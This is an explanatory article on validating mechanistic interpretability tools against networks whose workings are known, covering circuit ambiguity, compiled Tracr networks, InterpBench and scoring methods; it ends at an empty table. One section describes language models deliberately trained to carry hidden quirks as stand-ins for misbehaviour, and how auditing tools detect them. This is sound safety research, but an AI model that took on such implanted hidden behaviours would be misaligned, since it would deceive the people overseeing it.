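# Reference computations for validating interpretability tools

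## Why interpretability tools need a network whose workings are known

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its mechanistic branch tries to work out which properties of the input the network represents and the steps by which it turns them into an answer. Researchers have many tools for this, but they mostly apply them to networks that nobody understands, so they have no known answer to check the results against. A reference computation would provide one, because it is a network, or a set of artificial data, whose workings people know beforehand. A tool passes the test if it recovers those workings.

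### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. The steps use numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with each input. A neuron is a single position in a layer and has one activation.

Most current work concerns the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. This running vector is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps, leaving out some rescaling, as

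h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ the stream as it leaves.

Attention heads do the first step, moving information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much to draw from each of the others (in a model that generates text, only from earlier ones), blends their contents in those proportions and adds the blend to the stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer does the second step, working on one token at a time. It spreads the token's vector over a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, such as replacing negative values with zero, and adds the result back to the stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP layer then combines them into a stronger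 signal for the Golden Gate Bridge.

The obvious way to read such a network is neuron by neuron, and it mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the usual assumption is that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. On the strong form of this assumption an activation vector is roughly a sum

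α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature on the current input. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, with well-documented exceptions.

A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. This would explain why single neurons respond to several concepts, since each neuron would lie partly along the directions of many features. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

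A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. In a graph of the whole network, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is a small subgraph. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sets out the usual version, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. All later layers can read what a component adds to the residual stream, so an edge can join components many layers apart.

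To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it. They replace its activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and check whether the output changes. Using a value from another input is called an interchange intervention, and it can give more specific evidence than the other two. Suppose a model is answering a question about Rome, and a researcher gives one attention head the activation it has on the same question about Paris. If the model then gives the answer for Paris, the head probably carries the name of the city.

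### Three families of tools

Circuit discovery takes a network and a task and returns a subgraph of the network. The task consists of inputs that exercise some ability and a measure of how well the network does on them. Much of this work looks for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP layers that reproduces the network's performance across all the inputs. Newer work traces how features interact on a single input.

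A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no task. It takes in a large collection of activation vectors, typically from one place in the network being studied, and learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions. It outputs the dictionary and, for every input, the entries used and their strengths. If the sum above describes the network being studied, the entries should be that network's features. The entries have no names, so a person or another model has to study the inputs that activate each one and propose what it means.

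Parameter decomposition works on a network's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that splits a language model's weights into simple subcomponents, only a small fraction of which are needed for any one input. The training procedure checks this by ablating the other subcomponents, including with ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. The method outputs the subcomponents and identifies which ones each input requires.

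A subgraph, a dictionary and a list of weight pieces are different kinds of output, so a reference answer for checking one may not work for the others.

### Plausible explanations that are false

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For a random selection of neurons in the final layer, they read the ten sentences from a collection that activated each neuron most. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to something different in each of three collections. Its top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported a historical event, and those from novels had characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

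Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators, who did not know which sets were which, both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences from neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They also both found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences from randomly chosen directions, which there is no reason to think are meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction belong to some coherent cluster. Each collection of text occupies its own region, so each supplies a different cluster. The annotated sample is small and comes from one model, but the mechanism would apply wherever similar inputs have similar activations.

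Other methods have also returned convincing explanations of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects such cases, including some from sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper also reports an experiment with probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network is therefore a useful control and easy to make, but it can only test whether a method reports a finding when there is nothing to find.

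Researchers who study circuits have a stronger kind of evidence. They ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the network can still do the task. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the whole network's behaviour on its own. A wrong circuit will often fail this causal test, but an incomplete one can pass, as a small example in the same paper shows. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, so A = X and B = X, and the output is Y = A OR B, which always equals X. If B is set to zero, the output still equals X, so {A} counts as a perfectly faithful circuit. By the same reasoning, so do {B} and {A, B}. Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied, and both omit a working pathway.

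An interchange intervention identifies the correct circuit in this case. If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. But whoever runs this test already knows that there are two pathways and where they are.

Many different explanations can fit a trained network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and then tested every possible circuit. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network without error, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps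 under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Interchange interventions can even succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network in which neuron h₃ carries the answer to the output. Neuron h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while h₂ is connected to the output but is normally dormant. Patching the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the output just as patching h₃ would.

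Networks this small, with a single task and capacity to spare, may be unusually bad cases. Training the XOR-sized network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in the Pythia family of language models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used both pretrained language models and partly artificial models with known mechanisms. It constructed pairs of circuits of equal size in which the one with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour on new inputs, and more searching will not help when the score ranks the wrong circuit higher.

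For some purposes, an explanation that lets people predict and control a network seems good enough, even if other explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. It is less satisfactory for testing whether a tool finds mechanisms, because a tool that returns one of 85 perfect circuits may return a different one on the next run. The researchers could see every weight in their network, but that did not settle which explanation was correct. Nobody had designed the network, so they could not check the explanations against a design.

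### The microprocessor

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided it by studying something people had designed. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had already reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs, and a simulator gave the state of every transistor at every moment. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the recorded transistor states as if they had come from an animal.

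Researchers studying the chip could say in advance what a good answer looked like, because computer science students routinely learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that adds them.

Jonas and Kording first used lesions, an older name for ablations. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 1,565 made no difference, and 186 stopped exactly one game. Some of those 186 stopped only Donkey Kong, but they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

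The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those examined had a direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, even though the chip physically has only one. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future, found some real influences but missed others, including the accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall.

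The method in the study most similar to a sparse autoencoder was non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites the activity of all the transistors as a combination of a few underlying signals. It recovered signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, and researchers would probably praise a tool that found similar ones in a language model, but they explain very little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording also set the number of signals by hand, choosing six because it gave the most interpretable results.

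How much of this failure is due to the methods is debatable. Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, and they describe their use of the techniques as naïve. Each game also engages many of the chip's functions at once, and they write that they could have learned more from the lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Testing a tool on a known system can therefore make it look worse than it is if the task is badly chosen. Even so, the brightness curves and the game-specific transistors would have looked like findings in a brain, and Jonas and Kording could see that they were misleading only because they knew the chip's design.

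They proposed routinely validating methods on processors and other complex systems with a known ground truth before trusting those methods on brains. They see little reason to expect a method that fails on a simple processor to work on something far more complicated. Interpretability researchers can follow this advice more easily than neuroscientists, because they can build new networks at will and change any number inside them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) have called for an agreed model organism in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The 6502 itself is unsuitable because it has neither learned weights nor superposition. It remains to be decided which network should replace it, and whether any single network should, since the three families of tools describe a network so differently.

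## What a reference computation must provide

Biologists study a few species in great depth, such as the fruit fly, the mouse and the bacterium *E. coli*, so that they can check new results against old ones and apply their tools to other species. Sharkey and colleagues ask which network should play this role in mechanistic interpretability, and report that the field has not agreed on one. Their ideal candidate is open source, cheap and easy to use, and representative of a broad range of systems. Other researchers should be able to repeat its training exactly, on public data, and it should come in several versions trained from different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the starting weights.

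These criteria come from discussions among interpretability researchers at several organisations, which the AI company Conjecture summarised in 2022. Researchers want several seeds because a finding in one copy could be an accident of its training run, and only a comparison across copies can show how often it recurs. Repeatable training matters for finding out when a mechanism formed. According to the summary, ease of interpretation can conflict with typicality. Networks with the SoLU activation function seem easier to interpret than others, but most networks in production do not use it.

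Early work on image classifiers used a network called InceptionV1 as its standard test subject. With transformers, researchers have often turned to very small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2) or to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Neither is very representative, because the addition networks do a single task and GPT-2 Small cannot do many of the tasks that interest researchers now. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 Small in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability tools. On sentences that end by asking which of two people received something, it chose the right name 92% of the time, but it answered only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions correctly and almost no addition problems. For researchers who need versions trained from different random seeds or snapshots from training,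 which most models lack, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests the Pythia family and OLMo 2.

These criteria are not enough for a reference computation, because a network could meet all of them without anyone knowing how it works. The same is true of the fruit fly, which is useful because many people have studied it, not because anyone designed it. A shared object of study would help interpretability in the same way, although Sharkey and colleagues warn that choices made in studying it could steer the field in a poor direction.

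### Models trained to misbehave

AI safety researchers also use "model organism" for a language model deliberately trained to misbehave, or to show a harmless quirk as a stand-in for misbehaviour, to test whether a tool can find what the training put there. The model's makers know only the behaviour, which many different mechanisms could produce.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects what interpretability tools find when the behaviour stays the same. They trained 61 small models to have one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they used seven training methods, tuned so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. They applied four tools that read or alter a model's activations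 and checked whether the tools revealed the quirk.

In most cases the easiest model was much easier to read than the hardest, even though the two behaved almost alike. The ranking of training methods by readability also changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. The researchers made 96 more models by training fresh ones to imitate the outputs of a model that already had the quirk, and these were generally much harder to read. A tool's success on a single model organism may therefore depend largely on how that model was trained.

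A tool can succeed without finding a mechanism. If it outputs the word "submarine", an investigator can guess the quirk without learning which components detect a military context or how they change the model's reply. These models are good tests of auditing, where the aim is to discover the behaviour, but testing a circuit or a dictionary of features requires a more detailed reference answer.

### An answer at the level the tool reports

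A reference computation must provide the correct answer in the same form as the tool's output. Validating circuit discovery requires a list of the true components and connections. Validating a sparse autoencoder requires the true feature directions and a record of when each feature is active. Validating parameter decomposition requires the true parts of the weights. A complete description of the network's outputs is not detailed enough, since the small XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied had many circuits with identical outputs.

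Anyone can read a network's weights, but the weights alone do not determine how to divide them into parts. For example, a layer that copies two inputs, x and y, to two outputs can be split into a piece that copies x and a piece that copies y. It can also be split into a piece that copies what x and y have in common and a piece that copies their difference. Both pairs add up to the same matrix, as do infinitely many others. If x and y are never active together, the first split is better by the standard of parameter decomposition, because it needs only one piece for each input. A reference for this kind of tool must therefore specify the inputs as well as the weights.

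Known features are valuable because a tool can score well on the usual indirect measures even when the features it finds are wrong. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four designs of autoencoder on artificial activations with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. On a real language model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would have seen only the explained variance.

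*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) finds no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, so researchers have to build networks whose circuits are known. The networks in Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues' *InterpBench* (2024) have known circuits of attention heads and MLP layers, but each network does only one task and has too few features to test sparse autoencoders well. Artificial activations made by adding up known directions have features but no circuit.

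### Equivalent answers

If several answers are equally correct, a score that accepts only one of them will penalise tools at random. Some equivalences are trivial, such as two dictionaries that list the same features in different orders. A scorer therefore has to pair learned features with true ones before comparing them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, chooses the pairing that has the greatest total similarity in direction while using each feature at most once, then averages the similarity over the pairs.

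Other equivalences are harder to handle. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 dictionary entries on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. The autoencoders differed only in their random seed but shared only about 30% of their features. This may be partly because some features lie together in a small subspace, such as a plane, and each run learns different directions within it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reproduced this with artificial data. Their autoencoders could recover the subspace that held the true features, but the individual features changed from seed to seed. An autoencoder like this would fail on a score based on single directions but get credit on one that compares subspaces.

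A score is also too lenient if it counts any circuit that reproduces the output as correct, because it then measures only faithfulness and the known answer adds nothing. The builder of a reference has to decide beforehand which differences matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit, each with its own remedy. Probes and autoencoders are often underconstrained, so it helps to restrict the permitted explanations, for example to simpler ones. Circuits can be ambiguous because of redundant pathways, so they need more targeted interventions.

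### No hidden computation

The recorded answer may be incomplete even when its makers believe it is complete. Suppose someone trains a network to find the larger of two numbers, arranges for one attention head to do the comparison, and records that head as the whole circuit. Unless the training prevents it, a second head may learn to do part of the comparison. A tool that correctly reports both heads would then score lower than one that misses the second. Gupta and colleagues found this problem in networks trained to follow a known circuit, and removed it by penalising any influence from outside the circuit.

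The builder can test whether the supposedly unused parts really are unused by ablating them. Ablating one part at a time is not enough when either of two parts can produce the output alone, like A and B in a network that outputs A OR B. The builder should also ablate the parts in groups, and with more than one replacement value.

### Resemblance to ordinary networks, and difficulty

Most people who use these tools want to apply them to networks that nobody designed. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises the concern that findings from synthetic transformers may not carry over to ordinarily trained ones. Szablewski and colleagues make this concern more concrete. Their models differed only in how they were trained, and this changed which ones the tools could interpret.

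Artificial networks can make a tool look better or worse than it is. If a network's unused weights are all zero, anyone can find its circuit by looking for the nonzero weights. A tool that assumes features overlap may do badly on a network where none do, but this would be a poor reason to reject it.

The reference must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because a test cannot rank tools that all find the whole circuit or all do no better than chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that sparse autoencoders have lacked a suitable test, because scores on language models are too noisy to separate similar designs and the usual artificial data sets are too small and unrealistic. Avoiding both extremes of difficulty probably requires a range of tasks, as a single task can quickly become too easy when tools improve.

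### Controls and noise

A tool's score means little unless we know what a useless tool would score. Korznikov and colleagues made deliberately poor autoencoders for real activations by forcing either the feature directions or their pattern of activity to be random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On using features to edit a model's behaviour, the random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Most of what these measures detect therefore does not depend on having learned the right features.

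Randomising the network is a different control from randomising the tool. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied autoencoders to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to versions of them with randomised weights, and found broadly similar automatic scores for the two. Full randomisation is a fairly crude comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests milder ones, such as resetting a single block or using a snapshot from partway through training. If a tool reports the same circuit after someone resets the block containing it, the report cannot depend on what that block learned.

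When the answer is known, researchers can also check how a score rates a perfect result. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder directly from the true features and spoiled another in three ways, twice by randomising its weights and once by shuffling its dictionary. A score that does not put the perfect autoencoder well above the spoiled ones is faulty.

Chanin also proposes that a score should give the same result when someone repeats the evaluation with another random seed, and that it should vary much more between tools than within one training run. Among the standard scores for sparse autoencoders, the noise from repeating the evaluation differed by a factor of nearly 100, and a tool's leaderboard rank on a very noisy score may be mostly luck.

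### Scoring a list of edges

Circuit discovery tools usually give each edge an importance score and keep the edges above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff keeps more true edges, but also more false ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of true edges kept against the share of false edges kept at every cutoff. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) drew such curves for circuits, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used the area under them to compare tools. The later paper used circuits that people had found by hand as its reference, so the area measured agreement with earlier researchers, whereas it would measure correctness if the reference circuit were known by construction.

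Suppose a tool ranks ten edges, four of which are true (T) and six false (F), and the order from most to least important is

T T F T F F T F F F

The area under the curve equals the share of true-false pairs that the tool puts in the right order. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The true edges in first and second place each rank above all six false edges, which makes 12 correct pairs. The true edge in fourth place ranks above five false edges, and the one in seventh place ranks above three. The total is 20 correct pairs, so the area is 20/24, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

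A score of 0.83 on such a small circuit is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 210 ways to arrange four true and six false edges, 12 score at least 20 out of 24, so a random ranking would do at least this well about 6% of the time. The score also changes only in steps of 1/24, or about 0.04, which is too coarse to separate similar tools. Larger circuits, or many small ones, would reduce both problems.

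The area also doesn't show where in the ranking the mistakes are. The ranking T T F F T T F F F F also has 20 correct pairs, but someone who keeps the top four edges gets three true edges from the first ranking and only two from this one.

This matters more when true edges are rare, as they are in most large networks. Suppose ten of 1,000 edges are true, and a tool ranks them 91st to 100th. Each true edge ranks above 900 of the 990 false ones, so the area is 0.91, yet the tool's 90 highest-ranked edges are all false. Precision (the share of kept edges that are true) and recall (the share of true edges that are kept) are therefore worth reporting when the tool keeps as many edges as the real circuit has. In this example both would be zero.

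None of these numbers measures what an edge does. A network that outputs A OR B can have the same wiring as one that outputs A AND B, so the correct list of edges is the same for both, and a tool could score 1 on each without distinguishing them. To test whether a tool can distinguish them, the reference has to include the value each node should take on each input, and the tool has to predict those values or the effects of changing them.

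### Certainty against realism

These requirements are hard to meet together, especially certainty about the answer and realism. Translating a program directly into weights gives a network whose circuit is known exactly, but the network is unlike those that ordinary training produces. Ordinary training gives a realistic network, but then the circuit is unknown. Gupta and colleagues tried to get both by training networks to follow a known circuit, but the gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the network) were very small. They suspect this happened because they trained the networks until they matched the circuit perfectly. The small gradients may have put tools that rely on gradients at a disadvantage.

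A similar conflict affects models trained to have a quirk. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models, each trained to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, the models kept about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47% for the naturalness of their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a less damaging method. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, tended to improve most at exposing the rule where general ability recovered most.

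They also suggest mixing the weights of the original model, W₀, with those of the trained one, W₁:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

At q = 0 the model is completely natural and has no quirk, and at q = 1 it has the full quirk and all the damage. The best setting is somewhere in between. Changing q adjusts this trade-off, but no value of q reveals the mechanism.

Other requirements also conflict. Overlapping features make a reference more realistic and more difficult, but probably also increase the number of answers nearly as good as the intended one. A score that accepts more equivalent answers is fairer to each tool but distinguishes less sharply between tools. Using several seeds helps with statistics, but if training doesn't constrain the mechanism, each seed may produce a different one and need its own answer.

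Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a practical reason to accept some loss of realism. Their artificial data follow the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions, and they argue that an autoencoder that fails under such favourable conditions is very unlikely to work on a real language model. An unrealistic reference could then be used to rule tools out, even if success on it proved little. This holds only if the artificial case is easier than the real one in every respect that matters to the tool.

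Results from Mueller and colleagues suggest that a tool's score on a known circuit may not predict its score on a real language model. They tested exact edge patching, which replaces the activation passing along one edge at a time and measures the effect on the output. On a network with a known circuit, its area under the ROC curve was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of a random ranking. On GPT-2 Small, doing much the same task, it narrowly had the best score of all the tools for faithfulness, which measures how well the chosen edges reproduce the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, or that the effects of single edges are a poor guide to what happens when many are removed together. Anyone screening tools on the known circuit would have rejected this one, which might have been a mistake. But nobody knows whether the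 edges it chose in GPT-2 Small were the right ones, because faithfulness doesn't measure that.

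## Networks built to carry out a known program

When the reference is a circuit that people found in a trained network, a tool's score partly measures its agreement with the earlier tools they used. Researchers can avoid this circularity by writing the program first and then making a network that runs it, because the answer then doesn't depend on any interpretability tool. The program also specifies the value that each component should hold on every input, which a list of edges does not. Short programs are easy to write, so researchers can have dozens of test cases, whereas people have traced only a handful of circuits by hand.

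*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a program directly into the weights of a transformer. The paper compares interpretability research without such networks to developing a microscope lens without ever testing it on a familiar object.

### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr accepts programs in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once. Its elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Its select and aggregate operations move information between positions, as an attention head does. The select operation marks which positions each position reads from, and the aggregate operation averages the values at those positions.

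The main example in *Tracr* is a three-line program that computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the sequence x a c x, it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

`is_x = (tokens == "x")`

This gives 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere.

`prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`

This marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.

`frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`

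This averages `is_x` over the marked positions. At the third position it averages 1, 0 and 0, which gives 1/3.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node per operation and lists every value that each operation could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and maximum length are finite. It then translates each operation into a piece of an MLP or attention layer, orders the pieces so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. For this program, the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the identity and position of each token, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

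The finished network has two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because Tracr's networks always start with one. The first MLP layer writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is x. In the second attention layer, one head gives each pair of positions a score of 1 if the program selects it and 0 otherwise. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the step that turns them into proportions, so the selected positions share the attention almost equally and the rest get practically none. The head averages `is_x`, weighted by those proportions, and writes the result into `frac_prevs`. The last MLP layer does nothing. A special token marks the start of every sequence, and a head attends to it by default when the program selects no other position.

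| | start | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` after the first MLP layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` after the second attention layer | unused | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A circuit discovery tool should therefore return the first MLP layer, the head in the second attention layer, and the connections that link them to each other, to the input and to the output.

### Why compiled weights are unrealistic

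Compiled networks are easy to tell apart from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, that no features are in superposition, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. Each variable also has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so a researcher can read the computation directly from it. RASP also limits what the networks can do. Its programs return a definite output, whereas a language model returns probabilities, and many of the model's components only make some words slightly more or less likely.

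Lindner and colleagues accept most of this and describe success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. They tried to make the networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept all other weights fixed and penalised any change in the output of the network or of its layers. The fraction program needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14 to work as well as before. In a version with 8 dimensions, the matrix discarded the tokens a, b and c, which the program does not need, and mostly kept `is_x` and `frac_prevs` apart. The position numbers overlapped, which is a form of superposition.

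Compressing a network that sorts numbers changed its computation. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original represents each number's destination with a separate dimension for every possible position, while the compressed network seems to use one dimension, where the size of the value gives the position. The compiler's record of the steps was therefore no longer an exact description of what the network computed. Gupta and colleagues add that compression does not change the network's structure, so any component that was entirely zero stays zero.

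### Training a network to follow a circuit

Another way to get realistic weights is to train a new network to imitate the compiled one's internal computation as well as its outputs. Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this. The researcher chooses a component of the new network for each variable in the known circuit. Training applies the same interchange intervention to the circuit and the new network, and penalises the new network if their outputs differ.

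Suppose a program adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. Given 2, 3 and 4, it computes a partial sum of 5 and returns 9. If we replace that 5 with 30, the partial sum from a second input of 10, 20 and 30, the program returns 30 + 4 = 34. A network built to carry out this program must also return 34 when the component assigned to the partial sum takes its value from the second input. A network that adds the last two numbers first would have no component that passes this test on all inputs.

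If H is the known circuit, N the new network, b the original input, s the input that supplies the replacement, V a variable of the circuit and Π(V) the matching components, the penalty is

L_IIT = Loss( H(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)) )

where H(b, s, V) is the output of H on b when V takes its value from s, and likewise for N.

This never touches the components that match nothing in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, of which only one belongs to the circuit. One set of values that would cause trouble is

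A = 3x, B = x + 1, C = 1 − x

with a network that adds up all three. The output is always 3x + 2. If A, the node in the circuit, takes its value from another input x′, the output becomes 3x′ + 2, exactly as the program predicts, because B and C still add up to 2. Training has nothing to correct, yet B and C supply part of the answer and both vary with the input. A tool that reported them would be right, and would lose points for it.

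The strict version of the method (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. It picks a node U outside the circuit, replaces its value with the one from s, and requires the network still to give y, the correct answer for b:

L_strict = Loss( y, N(b, s, U) )

In the example, replacing B alone changes the output by x′ − x, so the strictness loss penalizes the network until B no longer affects the output. Another term rewards correct answers when there is no intervention. The strictness loss still permits constants. If A = 3x, B = 2 and C = 0, replacing B with its value on another input changes nothing, so the loss doesn't penalize the network even though B supplies the 2.

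### InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 networks trained in this way. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and 59 came from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs that Thurnherr and Scheurer generated with language models. The last network follows a simplified version of a circuit previously described in GPT-2 Small. The main evaluation used 16 of the program-based networks, and Gupta and colleagues added the other 69 later. The 16 programs include the fraction program, one that removes repeated tokens, and one that flags spam by its keywords. The networks have more attention heads than the programs need, up to four per layer, so that some heads are outside the circuit. Training continued until the main networks passed every interchange test on held-out inputs.

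Plain IIT failed to produce the intended circuits. Nodes outside them often affected the output, as the 3x + 2 example would suggest. With the strictness loss, replacing any single outside node changed at most 1% of outputs on 14 of the 16 tasks, and at most 4% and 9% on the other two. Conversely, in the task that copies its input, at least one component listed in the circuit had no measurable effect when replaced, so a tool could lose points for leaving it out.

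To check how realistic the networks were, Gupta and colleagues compared them with networks trained normally on the same tasks. For the fraction program, they measured how far apart the distributions of weights were, on a scale where 0 means identical. The compiled network was 6.87 from the normal one, and the strictly trained network was 0.16 from it. They also pruned each kind of network with a circuit discovery tool at many cutoffs and recorded the accuracy that remained. Across five tasks, the results for strictly trained networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for normal networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones. The same tool generally found circuits less accurately in the strictly trained networks than in the compiled ones. These are fairly good signs of realism, but the normal networks were tiny transformers that each did one small task, and two networks can have the same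 distribution of weights arranged quite differently.

Strict training does not always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* tried to add networks for 30 more TracrBench programs but ended up with eight. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. A collection made this way favours programs that are easy to train into a network.

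### Five tools compared

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit discovery tools on the 16 networks and scored them by the area under the ROC curve for edges. ACDC works backwards from the output, replaces the signal on each edge, and removes the edge if the output hardly changes. They tested two versions of subnetwork probing, one that masks nodes and one that masks edges. Both learn a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. EAP with integrated gradients makes the estimate more reliable by averaging gradients at several points between the original values and their replacements.

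The table compares ACDC with each of the other tools. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two tools were equally good. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen one from the other tool, so 0.5 means no advantage.

| Tool compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
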